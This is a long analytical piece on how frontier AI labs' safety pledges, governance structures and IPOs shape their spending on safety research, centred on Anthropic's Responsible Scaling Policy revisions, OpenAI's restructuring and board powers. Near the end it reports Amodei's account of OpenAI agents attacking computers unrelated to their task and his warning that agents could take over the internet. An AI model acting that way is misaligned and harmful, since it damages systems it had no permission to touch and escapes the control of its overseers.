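Anthropic's best-known promise was to allow time for safeguards to catch up with its models. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to put in place a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause development.

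Anthropic changed the policy several times before removing the pause commitment. In October 2024 it dropped tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. It extended one interval for full assessments from three months to six. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and kept its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

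Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to the second list alone. It now promises to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
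- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither condition covers the most likely case, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Conditional restraint also depends on rivals being able to observe each other quickly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether its conditions hold.

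The revision also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and publicly grade its own progress. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic hopes that publishing them will push it to do work that would "otherwise be challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource". It adds that such work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. This implies that even at the lab with perhaps the strongest reputation for safety, good intentions alone don't reliably get safety work the staff and compute it needs.

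### The case for the revision, and the case against

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Capability thresholds turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to establish that the risk was high. Newer models had appeared by the time longer laboratory studies finished. The federal government had also moved slowly on safety. And a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the strongest standard for protecting a model from theft isn't currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

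The underlying argument is that if Anthropic stopped while less careful labs continued, those labs would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do research on frontier models. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Gan's model gives this argument some support, since in the model a single lab that slows down achieves much less than a common rule.

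Critics mostly accept that a pause by one lab has limits, but they complain that the promise no longer serves its purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and that the new version is a plan Anthropic can change whenever it likes. If so, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's judgement, which a binding policy was supposed to make less necessary. thezvi also says that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

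Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's history with Anthropic's valuation, which was around $4 billion when the company made the promise and $380 billion when it removed the promise. The post does not claim that one caused the other, but the comparison shows why the date of a promise matters. In 2023 a pause was a distant possibility for a small company, so promising one put little money at risk. By 2026 a pause could have cost billions of dollars.

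The policy did change how Anthropic used its resources while it was in force. The company built better filters for chemical and biological weapons requests to meet its own standard, and activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. When Anthropic revised the policy, it published a list of changes, so anyone could see what it had dropped.

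The promise was weak because Anthropic could rewrite it before it became expensive to keep. By its own account, Anthropic restructured the policy before its models reached the levels that would trigger the hardest requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, the last being *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

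### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

One of those levels arrived within nine months. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate, based on about 11 weeks of internal data, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR also judged that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

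Five days later, in an amended share filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Declaring the threshold met early is the cautious choice, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

At the declared threshold, version 3.0 calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems check for trouble, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and outside review. It sets no minimum budget for any of these. It also doesn't require a company to delay if it is in a close race with careless rivals, and Amodei considers the race close. Anthropic's decision on 30 November to postpone its next training run therefore looks like a new choice made under the conditions of 2026 rather than the fulfilment of an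 old promise.

Anthropic has also made sacrifices that it hadn't promised, and a record of kept and broken promises would leave out most of them. According to thezvi, when a critic listed the policy revision among the company's failings, Amodei pointed to its strict filters on biology questions, its delayed release of the Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

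These three labs don't seem to have publicly pledged a share of their compute or staff to safety. They did promise to publish safety frameworks, which are their plans for managing severe risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five labs compared here, agreed to do this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul meeting, and Meta published its Frontier AI Framework about a week before the Paris one. xAI released only a draft by the deadline and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It published that version in August 2025, about three months late.

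Two of the three labs met the deadline, and the third missed one it had set for itself. Writing a framework takes a few people a few months, though, so it is a weak test of a lab's willingness to pay for safety. The frameworks describe dangerous capabilities, tests and safeguards, but none specifies how many people or processors a lab will devote to the work.

Following a framework for every new model takes more resources, and labs have been less consistent about it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, although it had promised governments that it would report on its most capable models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. If a lab decides which of its models count as "frontier", it can exempt a model from its promises about frontier models by classifying it differently.

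### Promises of money and access

OpenAI's more recent promises include a $25 billion commitment from the OpenAI Foundation, which has no time frame. The Foundation's $1 billion pledge of March 2026 is far easier to check because it covers a single year, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported. But that money is also for health research and work on the effects of AI on jobs and children, so the Foundation could keep its word and spend very little on alignment.

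OpenAI's promise of £5.6 million to Britain's Alignment Project is small but much clearer. The government institute that runs the fund would know if the money didn't arrive. The fund totals more than £27 million and had already awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026).

A lab can also promise more in an announcement than it later agrees to in a contract. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In November it signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation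 needs. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unflattering.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and links them to its commitments under the White House Accord, so they may yet grow into the fuller version.

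| Promise | Measurable? | Who could check | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | Partly; no schedule or definition of what counts | Only OpenAI | Team reportedly got 1% to 2% and closed in ten months; OpenAI says it is keeping the pledge, which runs to July 2027 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready (2023) | Partly; thresholds proved ambiguous | Mainly Anthropic | Removed in February 2026 |
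| Anthropic: risk report every three to six months (2026) | Yes | Anyone, for timing; outside reviewers, for content | Reports in February and August 2026; METR faulted the second |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI: safety framework by February 2025 | Yes | Anyone | Google DeepMind and Meta on time; xAI published a draft, then finished late |
| OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion (2025) | Amount only; no deadline | Readers of its accounts, eventually | Open |
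| OpenAI Foundation: $1 billion in a year (2026) | Yes, but not the share for safety | Readers of its accounts | Due in March 2027 |
| OpenAI: £5.6 million for the Alignment Project (2026) | Yes | Britain's AI Security Institute | Contributed to a fund that is making grants |
| OpenAI: evaluators with employee-level access (2026) | Partly | The evaluators | Narrower access for four organisations |

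The promises in the table that labs clearly kept mostly required few resources. This is probably both because labs keep promises that require few resources and drop those that require many, and because a promise to publish a document is easier to define than a promise to change how a company works.

### Why vague promises are cheap

A lab gets most of the benefit of a promise on the day it makes the promise. Researchers who care about safety become more willing to join, journalists write favourable stories, and legislators may feel less need to act. To keep the promise, the lab later has to take processors away from another team.

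Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping a promise would cost a lab $500 million in compute. Breaking it would cost $1 billion in lost recruits and goodwill, but only if people found out. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected cost of breaking the promise is $100 million, and a lab that cares only about money will break it. At 80%, the expected cost is $800 million, and the lab will keep the promise.

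In the Superalignment case, whether the public would learn of a broken promise depended on insiders. Departing staff risked losing their shares under exit agreements that forbade criticism, until Vox exposed the terms in May 2024 and OpenAI removed them. Vague wording protects a lab even after insiders talk, because the lab can argue that they misunderstood the promise. OpenAI's reply to the senators worked this way, whatever the company originally meant.

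Vague promises are also poor evidence of a lab's intentions. If breaking a promise has almost no consequences, a lab that doesn't intend to keep it can make the same announcement as one that does. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, so the sincere lab gets less credit than it deserves. Because a sincere lab would gain from making its promise easier to check, keeping the wording vague is some reason to doubt a lab's sincerity.

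Labs also have innocent reasons to keep their promises vague. In 2023 nobody knew how much compute alignment research could put to good use, and a team required to use a fixed amount might waste it. Anthropic found that lists of required controls for future models were too rigid. Specific promises also attract criticism. Anthropic has been criticized more for weakening its policy than Meta or xAI have for never making a comparable one, and labs will learn to make fewer promises if critics count only the broken ones.

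### What a checkable pledge would contain

A lab that wanted outsiders to believe it could promise, for example, that at least 10% of its research compute would go to safety research in every quarter of 2027 and 2028. To make this checkable, it would have to settle several details in advance:

- which work counts, such as alignment and interpretability research, and which doesn't, such as monitoring products or training chatbots on human feedback
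- what the 10% is a share of, including whether large training runs are part of the total
- how to count older chips, so that a team can't receive its share in obsolete hardware
- who approves extra requests between budgets, and how often they refuse
- which outside auditor can inspect the logs and publish the result without the lab's permission
- what happens after a shortfall, and how much notice the lab must give before it changes the terms.

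The quarterly minimum prevents a lab from postponing everything to the final year. The notice period addresses the problem in Anthropic's case, where the company could withdraw a commitment just before it took effect. A year's notice would let a lab adjust to real changes in circumstances while giving staff, customers and legislators time to respond.

Auditing would be the hardest part, but a safety pledge is easier to audit than hidden capabilities research. Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6% in audits for hidden research, which would make a 10% pledge nearly meaningless if it applied to safety audits too. A lab that wants credit for its safety work has to identify it, so the auditor can concentrate on that tenth of the compute and reject any project that mainly makes models more capable.

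Anthropic already has some of the procedures it would need to commit to a minimum level of safety resources. Version 3.0 of its policy requires a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, and makes one staff member responsible for ensuring that the policy gets "sufficient resources". Neither provision includes a number. But the company has already measured safety's share of its research compute for one week, so it could set a minimum for that share.

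## What charters, boards and share filings oblige labs to do

A lab's managers can rewrite a safety policy, as Anthropic did when it removed its promise to pause. A charter is harder to change because amending it usually requires a shareholder vote, and courts can enforce some of its terms. Charters and share filings therefore help show who could force a lab to spend more on safety or prevent it from doing so.

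### What the law asks of directors

Directors of an ordinary American company must run it for the long-term benefit of its shareholders, but they have a lot of freedom in how. Courts rarely overturn a decision by informed directors who have no personal stake in it. The boards of Alphabet and Meta could approve billions of dollars for safety research if they could plausibly connect the research to their company's future value.

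Directors would get into trouble mainly by admitting that they had stopped trying to benefit shareholders. This happened to the controlling owners of Craigslist, a classified-ads website. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a measure they had taken against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly because they defended it as protecting the site's public-service culture rather than its value.

Becoming a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, largely protects directors who want to spend on safety but does very little to make reluctant ones do so. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it doesn't say how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if they are informed and disinterested, and if their decision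 is one that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board could probably meet that standard whether it gave safety 1% or 40% of its research compute.

Charter documents quoted by Willison (2026) give Anthropic's public benefit purpose as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Building advanced AI is part of that purpose, so directors who used all the company's spare computing power to make Claude more capable could argue that they were serving the public benefit.

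Members of the public can't sue over the balance, even if a lab's decisions harm them. Only shareholders can, and in a private company they must own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, a shareholder would have needed about $19 billion in shares to sue. Since Anthropic listed, $2 million worth has been enough, or about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price.

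A small pension fund could therefore now sue Anthropic for neglecting safety. It would probably lose, because the legal test is lenient, and another shareholder could use the same provision to argue that the company spends too much on safety. Delaware also lets companies shield directors from paying damages for getting the balance wrong, so a successful suit would be more likely to end in a court order than in large damages.

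A company can drop its benefit corporation status. In Delaware, this takes a simple majority of the shares by default, though a charter can require more. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

### Anthropic's trustees, founders and employees

Anthropic divides its shares into five classes so that ownership and control of the company are largely separate, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and thezvi explain.

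| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and founders | One per share; 49.9% of ordinary votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain protected matters only | No |
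| N | Google, Amazon and the Public Benefit Fund | None on ordinary matters | Yes |

The Trust chooses most of Anthropic's board, but it could force more spending on safety only through the directors it picks. Anthropic's prospectus rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can't dismiss Amodei directly either. If the trustees thought safety research was short of compute and management disagreed, they would have to replace enough directors to create a new majority, which would then have to order a larger budget or appoint a chief executive who wanted one.

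The trustees would also need to know about the shortage. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they have a broad right to request information, but Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Neither of these exceptions seems to cover safety's share of research compute.

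It is harder to judge whether the trustees would use this power. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have protected the mission or made the trustees less independent. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They know how large organisations manage risk, but neither is an AI safety researcher. thezvi thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance in general than one for AI safety.

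The founders' single share decides the other three board seats and almost everything else that shareholders vote on. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can usually direct 50.1% of the votes, and Amodei can't do so alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders. Public investors could decide a contested vote only in that case.

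Thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. This presumably means changing the Trust's powers, since ordinary votes can't remove the Trust's directors and Class E shares count only on protected matters.

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter let large enough majorities of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* by ailabwatch. The new arrangement seems to move this power to override the trustees towards people who work at Anthropic. That makes it harder for outside investors to weaken the Trust to raise profits, but it also means the Trust can check Anthropic's management only as long as the founders and enough of the staff tolerate it.

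The balance will change as founders leave. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the founders' share normally ends after a further 450 days. The Trust would keep its four seats and public shareholders would elect the other directors, but only about a third of the directors would face election each year, which would make a quick takeover difficult. The Trust would then be much more powerful than it is now. But if AI develops as quickly as Anthropic expects, the most important decisions about safety spending will come while the founders are still in charge.

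### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so companies write these documents carefully and warn about almost every possible risk.

Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports that the company also warned it might delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of its public benefit. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

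These warnings give Anthropic more freedom, though no obligation, to spend on safety, because a shareholder who bought after reading them can hardly complain of being surprised.

The prospectus also gives Anthropic a reason to use its compute for work other than safety research. thezvi describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Safety research may benefit, since agents that can run capability experiments can also run safety experiments. But a company that tells investors it must automate AI research to survive will find it hard to delay that work.

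Anthropic also indicated that it would welcome outside evaluators without other labs doing the same, but that pacing would have to involve the whole industry. thezvi complains that the prospectus played down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Five weeks after filing, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals, so the prospectus was a poor guide to what the company would do. A careful company has good reason to promise investors less caution than it intends to show, because nobody sues over a sacrifice that turns out smaller than the company warned, and a firm promise to make sacrifices would limit its choices later.

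### OpenAI's board and the test of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board once had about as much formal power to put safety first as any board could. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit in control. The directors had no duty to increase profits.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

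An independent review later concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board demanded more safety research, but much better evidence that a board can't enforce a decision when almost all the staff would rather leave. The directors had the legal right to let OpenAI collapse, but its staff and technology would then have gone to Microsoft, with no nonprofit in charge.

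Anthropic's general counsel told clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen there, according to TIME. The documents don't establish whether that's true. Anthropic's trustees would face a similar problem if the staff sided with management. But a dispute over too little safety research might divide the staff differently, since many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI.

### The conditions that two states set

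OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have received shares and made charitable grants, but would no longer have controlled the company. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with both attorneys general, and public objections from former employees and others, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

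When the restructuring closed that October, the OpenAI Foundation received its 26% stake, along with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The attorneys general had also obtained several conditions:

- The Foundation can remove the company's directors as well as appoint them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' returns.
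- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra precautions, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not also be directors of the company.

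On paper, the second condition is stricter than anything in Delaware's general law on public benefit corporations. OpenAI's directors have to ignore returns when they decide safety questions, while Anthropic's have to weigh the two against each other. It is less clear how the condition applies to a budget. Releasing a risky model is plainly a safety question, but giving alignment 5% of compute instead of 10% may look like ordinary management. OpenAI's directors could also say that they need revenue to carry out the mission.

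The committee's powers affect spending more directly. If it blocks a model's release until OpenAI has reduced some risk, the company has to pay for the work or lose the sales. This would mostly increase spending on testing and safeguards, because they relate to a particular model. Releases don't depend on research into controlling future systems, so the committee has less power to make OpenAI fund it.

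The committee can also be slow to step in. Stokel-Walker explains that once the Safety Advisory Group has assessed a model, Altman or somebody he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, would then have to overrule a decision the company had already made.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than the earlier proposals, but that with that overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Whitehead notes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that many of these directors joined after Altman's return. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback.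 He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he and Kolter are the two separate directors. His appointment came about a month before the deadline.

OpenAI may therefore have the strictest safety terms of any lab compared here, but it accepted them while two state officials were deciding whether to challenge its plans. The terms are evidence of what external pressure can achieve, but we can infer little from them about what OpenAI would have written into its charter unprompted.

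### Safety budgets inside larger companies

One or two people control the shareholder vote at each of the companies that own Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Elon Musk has a clear voting majority at SpaceX, where insiders' shares carry ten votes each, according to Whitehead.

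No governing document at these companies is known to set aside money for AI safety or give an independent body power over it. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly so that Google wouldn't have sole control of very powerful AI. Google refused, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. Safety research at Google DeepMind now depends on the same yearly decisions as any other project at Alphabet.

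A lab inside a large company can still have a large safety budget. Alphabet had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so it could spend $1 billion a year on safety research, a quarter of one percent of that revenue, without asking an outside investor. Such a lab can fund safety research generously for as long as the company's leaders support it, but its researchers have nobody to appeal to if that support ends.

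Founder control can also protect a company from people who want more safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times notes that Meta had resisted for years shareholder activists who raised the issue at its annual meetings. Because of Zuckerberg's votes, the activists could never win without his support. The harm involved social media, but his votes also give him control over what Meta spends on frontier AI.

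Musk faces even fewer constraints. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas, which has a business court that Whitehead calls director-friendly, and it uses an exemption that lets controlled companies operate without an independent board. Hardly anyone could stop Musk from giving xAI the largest safety team in the industry, but nobody inside the company could make him create one.

### A lab with nothing to sell

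In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a lab that planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. The founders said this would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 the lab had raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion.

With no customers, the lab doesn't have to choose between serving them and running safety experiments. But without sales to pay for compute, it depends completely on investors, who will get a return only if the lab eventually produces something valuable or sells itself. Commercial pressure may come later but could be greater, because the lab would have one product and years of spending to justify. Three billion dollars is also less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025 alone.

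Safe Superintelligence has disclosed little about its governance, so the name and the founders' statements are most of what outsiders have to go on.

| Lab | Legal form | Who controls the board | Terms on safety | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed | The Trust for four seats, the founders for three | Directors must balance public benefit and returns | Shareholders with $2 million in shares |
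| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, private | OpenAI Foundation | Only the mission counts on safety questions; a committee can halt releases | The Foundation, two attorneys general and shareholders with 2% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | Page and Brin | None known | Nobody outside management |
| Meta | Ordinary company, listed | Zuckerberg | None known | Nobody outside management |
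| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed | Musk | None known | Nobody outside management |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private company | Not disclosed | None known | Not known |

No lab in the table is known to have a minimum safety budget in its governing documents. The labs differ in who may choose a large safety budget and how easily someone else could reverse that choice.

### Whether any structure can hold

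Some critics think even these differences hardly matter. They argue that only giant technology companies and very large investors can pay to train frontier models, and that these backers won't spend billions on a model the lab might withhold for the good of humanity. If a lab seemed likely to do that, its backers would move their money and processors to a rival, and the researchers would follow the processors. A lab that gave up too much profit would therefore fall behind the frontier, and the remaining labs would behave like profit-seekers whatever their charters require.

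On this view, a safety structure survives only because it hasn't yet required anyone to give up much. A lab's leaders can also persuade themselves not to use it. They need to be at the frontier to study dangerous models, and they need revenue to stay there, so they can defend almost any profitable decision as good for safety. The structure may also reassure legislators who would otherwise have passed a law.

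The best evidence for this argument is OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it supplied the company's processors and could hire its staff, and the board agreed to reinstate Altman within days.

Like the externality argument, this one implies that labs will neglect safety research that doesn't pay for itself, but it also implies that a founder or trustee with good intentions can't do much about this.

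The argument applies less easily to Anthropic in late 2026 than it did to OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's founders have half of the ordinary votes and its largest partners have none, so investors who dislike the safety budget can sell their shares but can't replace the people who set it. Anthropic also buys compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller companies, so no single supplier could shut it down as easily as Microsoft might have shut down OpenAI.

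Anthropic raised roughly $105 billion in November, bringing its cash and short-term investments to about $237 billion, not counting anything it has earned or spent since June. If the payments on its $800 billion of compute contracts fall evenly over ten years (they probably won't), this would cover about three years of payments without any revenue. Revenue would also continue during a pause in training, because customers could keep using the existing models. Anthropic can clearly afford a delay of months, though it couldn't afford to stop selling AI altogether.

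The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion regardless of how much compute it uses. These contracts put pressure on Anthropic to increase its sales. But if demand fell short, Anthropic would have processors it had already paid for and couldn't sell to customers, and using them for safety research would cost it almost nothing.

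Investors also bought the shares after Anthropic had warned them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic nevertheless sold its shares at $83, above its marketed range of $70 to $78, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. The shares might have sold for more without the status, but any discount didn't keep the company from raising a record sum. Buyers may have read the warnings as routine and expected Anthropic to make only small sacrifices, so their willingness to buy is weaker evidence than it seems.

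Anthropic's share structure also has a precedent among listed companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares it with those of Meta, Musk's companies and the New York Times. A family trust has elected most of the Times's directors for decades, largely to protect the newspaper's independence. Public shareholders have accepted this, though the Times never had to raise $100 billion to keep up with its competitors.

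The critics seem right that corporate structure won't make a lab fund safety research against its will, but too pessimistic about whether it can protect a lab that wants to. Founder control and cash have weakened the threat from investors, at least at Anthropic. The threat from staff remains, because no charter can stop researchers from leaving. The founders could also change their minds, and the structure would make that harder for anyone else to correct.

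### How a stock market listing changes the incentives

Anthropic's stock market listing gave it more money, but also more investors whose expectations it could fail to meet. In a message on the first day of trading, CEO Dario Amodei emphasised the money, writing that Anthropic was in a stronger financial position and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Courts usually treat statements this general as too vague for investors to sue over, so the pledge depends on Amodei choosing to keep it.

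Anthropic's shareholders can't win votes, so their pressure will come mostly through the share price. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That is around 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect fast growth, which depends on better models. Revenue grew 45% in that quarter, and thezvi still called this "not good growth" for Anthropic. If growth slows, the shares will probably fall, and the company will find it harder to attract staff with stock or to raise money on good terms.

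The founders also have a personal stake in the share price. Based on holdings listed by Financial Express, each had roughly $23.5 billion in shares at the first day's close, and together they owned about 9% of the company. A safety decision that cut the price by 10% would cost each founder about $2.4 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so only about $0.5 billion of that would come out of what they plan to keep. The rest would be lost to the causes they support, which might include AI safety, so a founder could resist a costly safety measure for unselfish reasons.

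For other employees, the listing made it easier to sell shares and leave. This could hurt safety research if experienced researchers retire early. It could also help, because people who no longer need the salary are freer to resign in protest or argue with management.

Listed companies must publish accounts every quarter, which give outsiders figures on research and compute. A shareholder could propose that Anthropic also report how much of its compute goes to safety. The founders have 50.1% of the votes on such proposals, so it would pass only if they agreed, and they could publish the figure without a vote anyway.

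OpenAI now expects to go public in 2027. Investors could then sue over how its directors balance profit and public benefit if they held $2 million in shares, instead of the 2% of the company they need now. Its prospectus would probably contain the most detailed accounts it has published. But no specific rule in American securities law requires a lab to report its safety spending, so OpenAI could leave the figure out, as Anthropic did.

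## Leaders' views on risk compared with what they fund

No known lab charter sets a minimum safety budget, so how much a lab spends on safety depends largely on what its leaders believe and whether they have the power to act on their beliefs.

### What the heads of the labs have said

In May 2023 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk had signed an open letter that March asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Mark Zuckerberg signed neither, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity.

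Amodei's warnings have been the most specific. He told US senators in July 2023 that AI able to "create large-scale destruction" might exist as soon as 2025, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he described OpenAI agents that had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

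Hassabis has talked more about competition. He said at an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) co-hosted that AI is arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body that would examine new models before release, with a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. He later wrote of Amodei's September essay that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

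Altman called losing control of the future to AI "unacceptable" that same month, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control. Musk responded to Amodei with just "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

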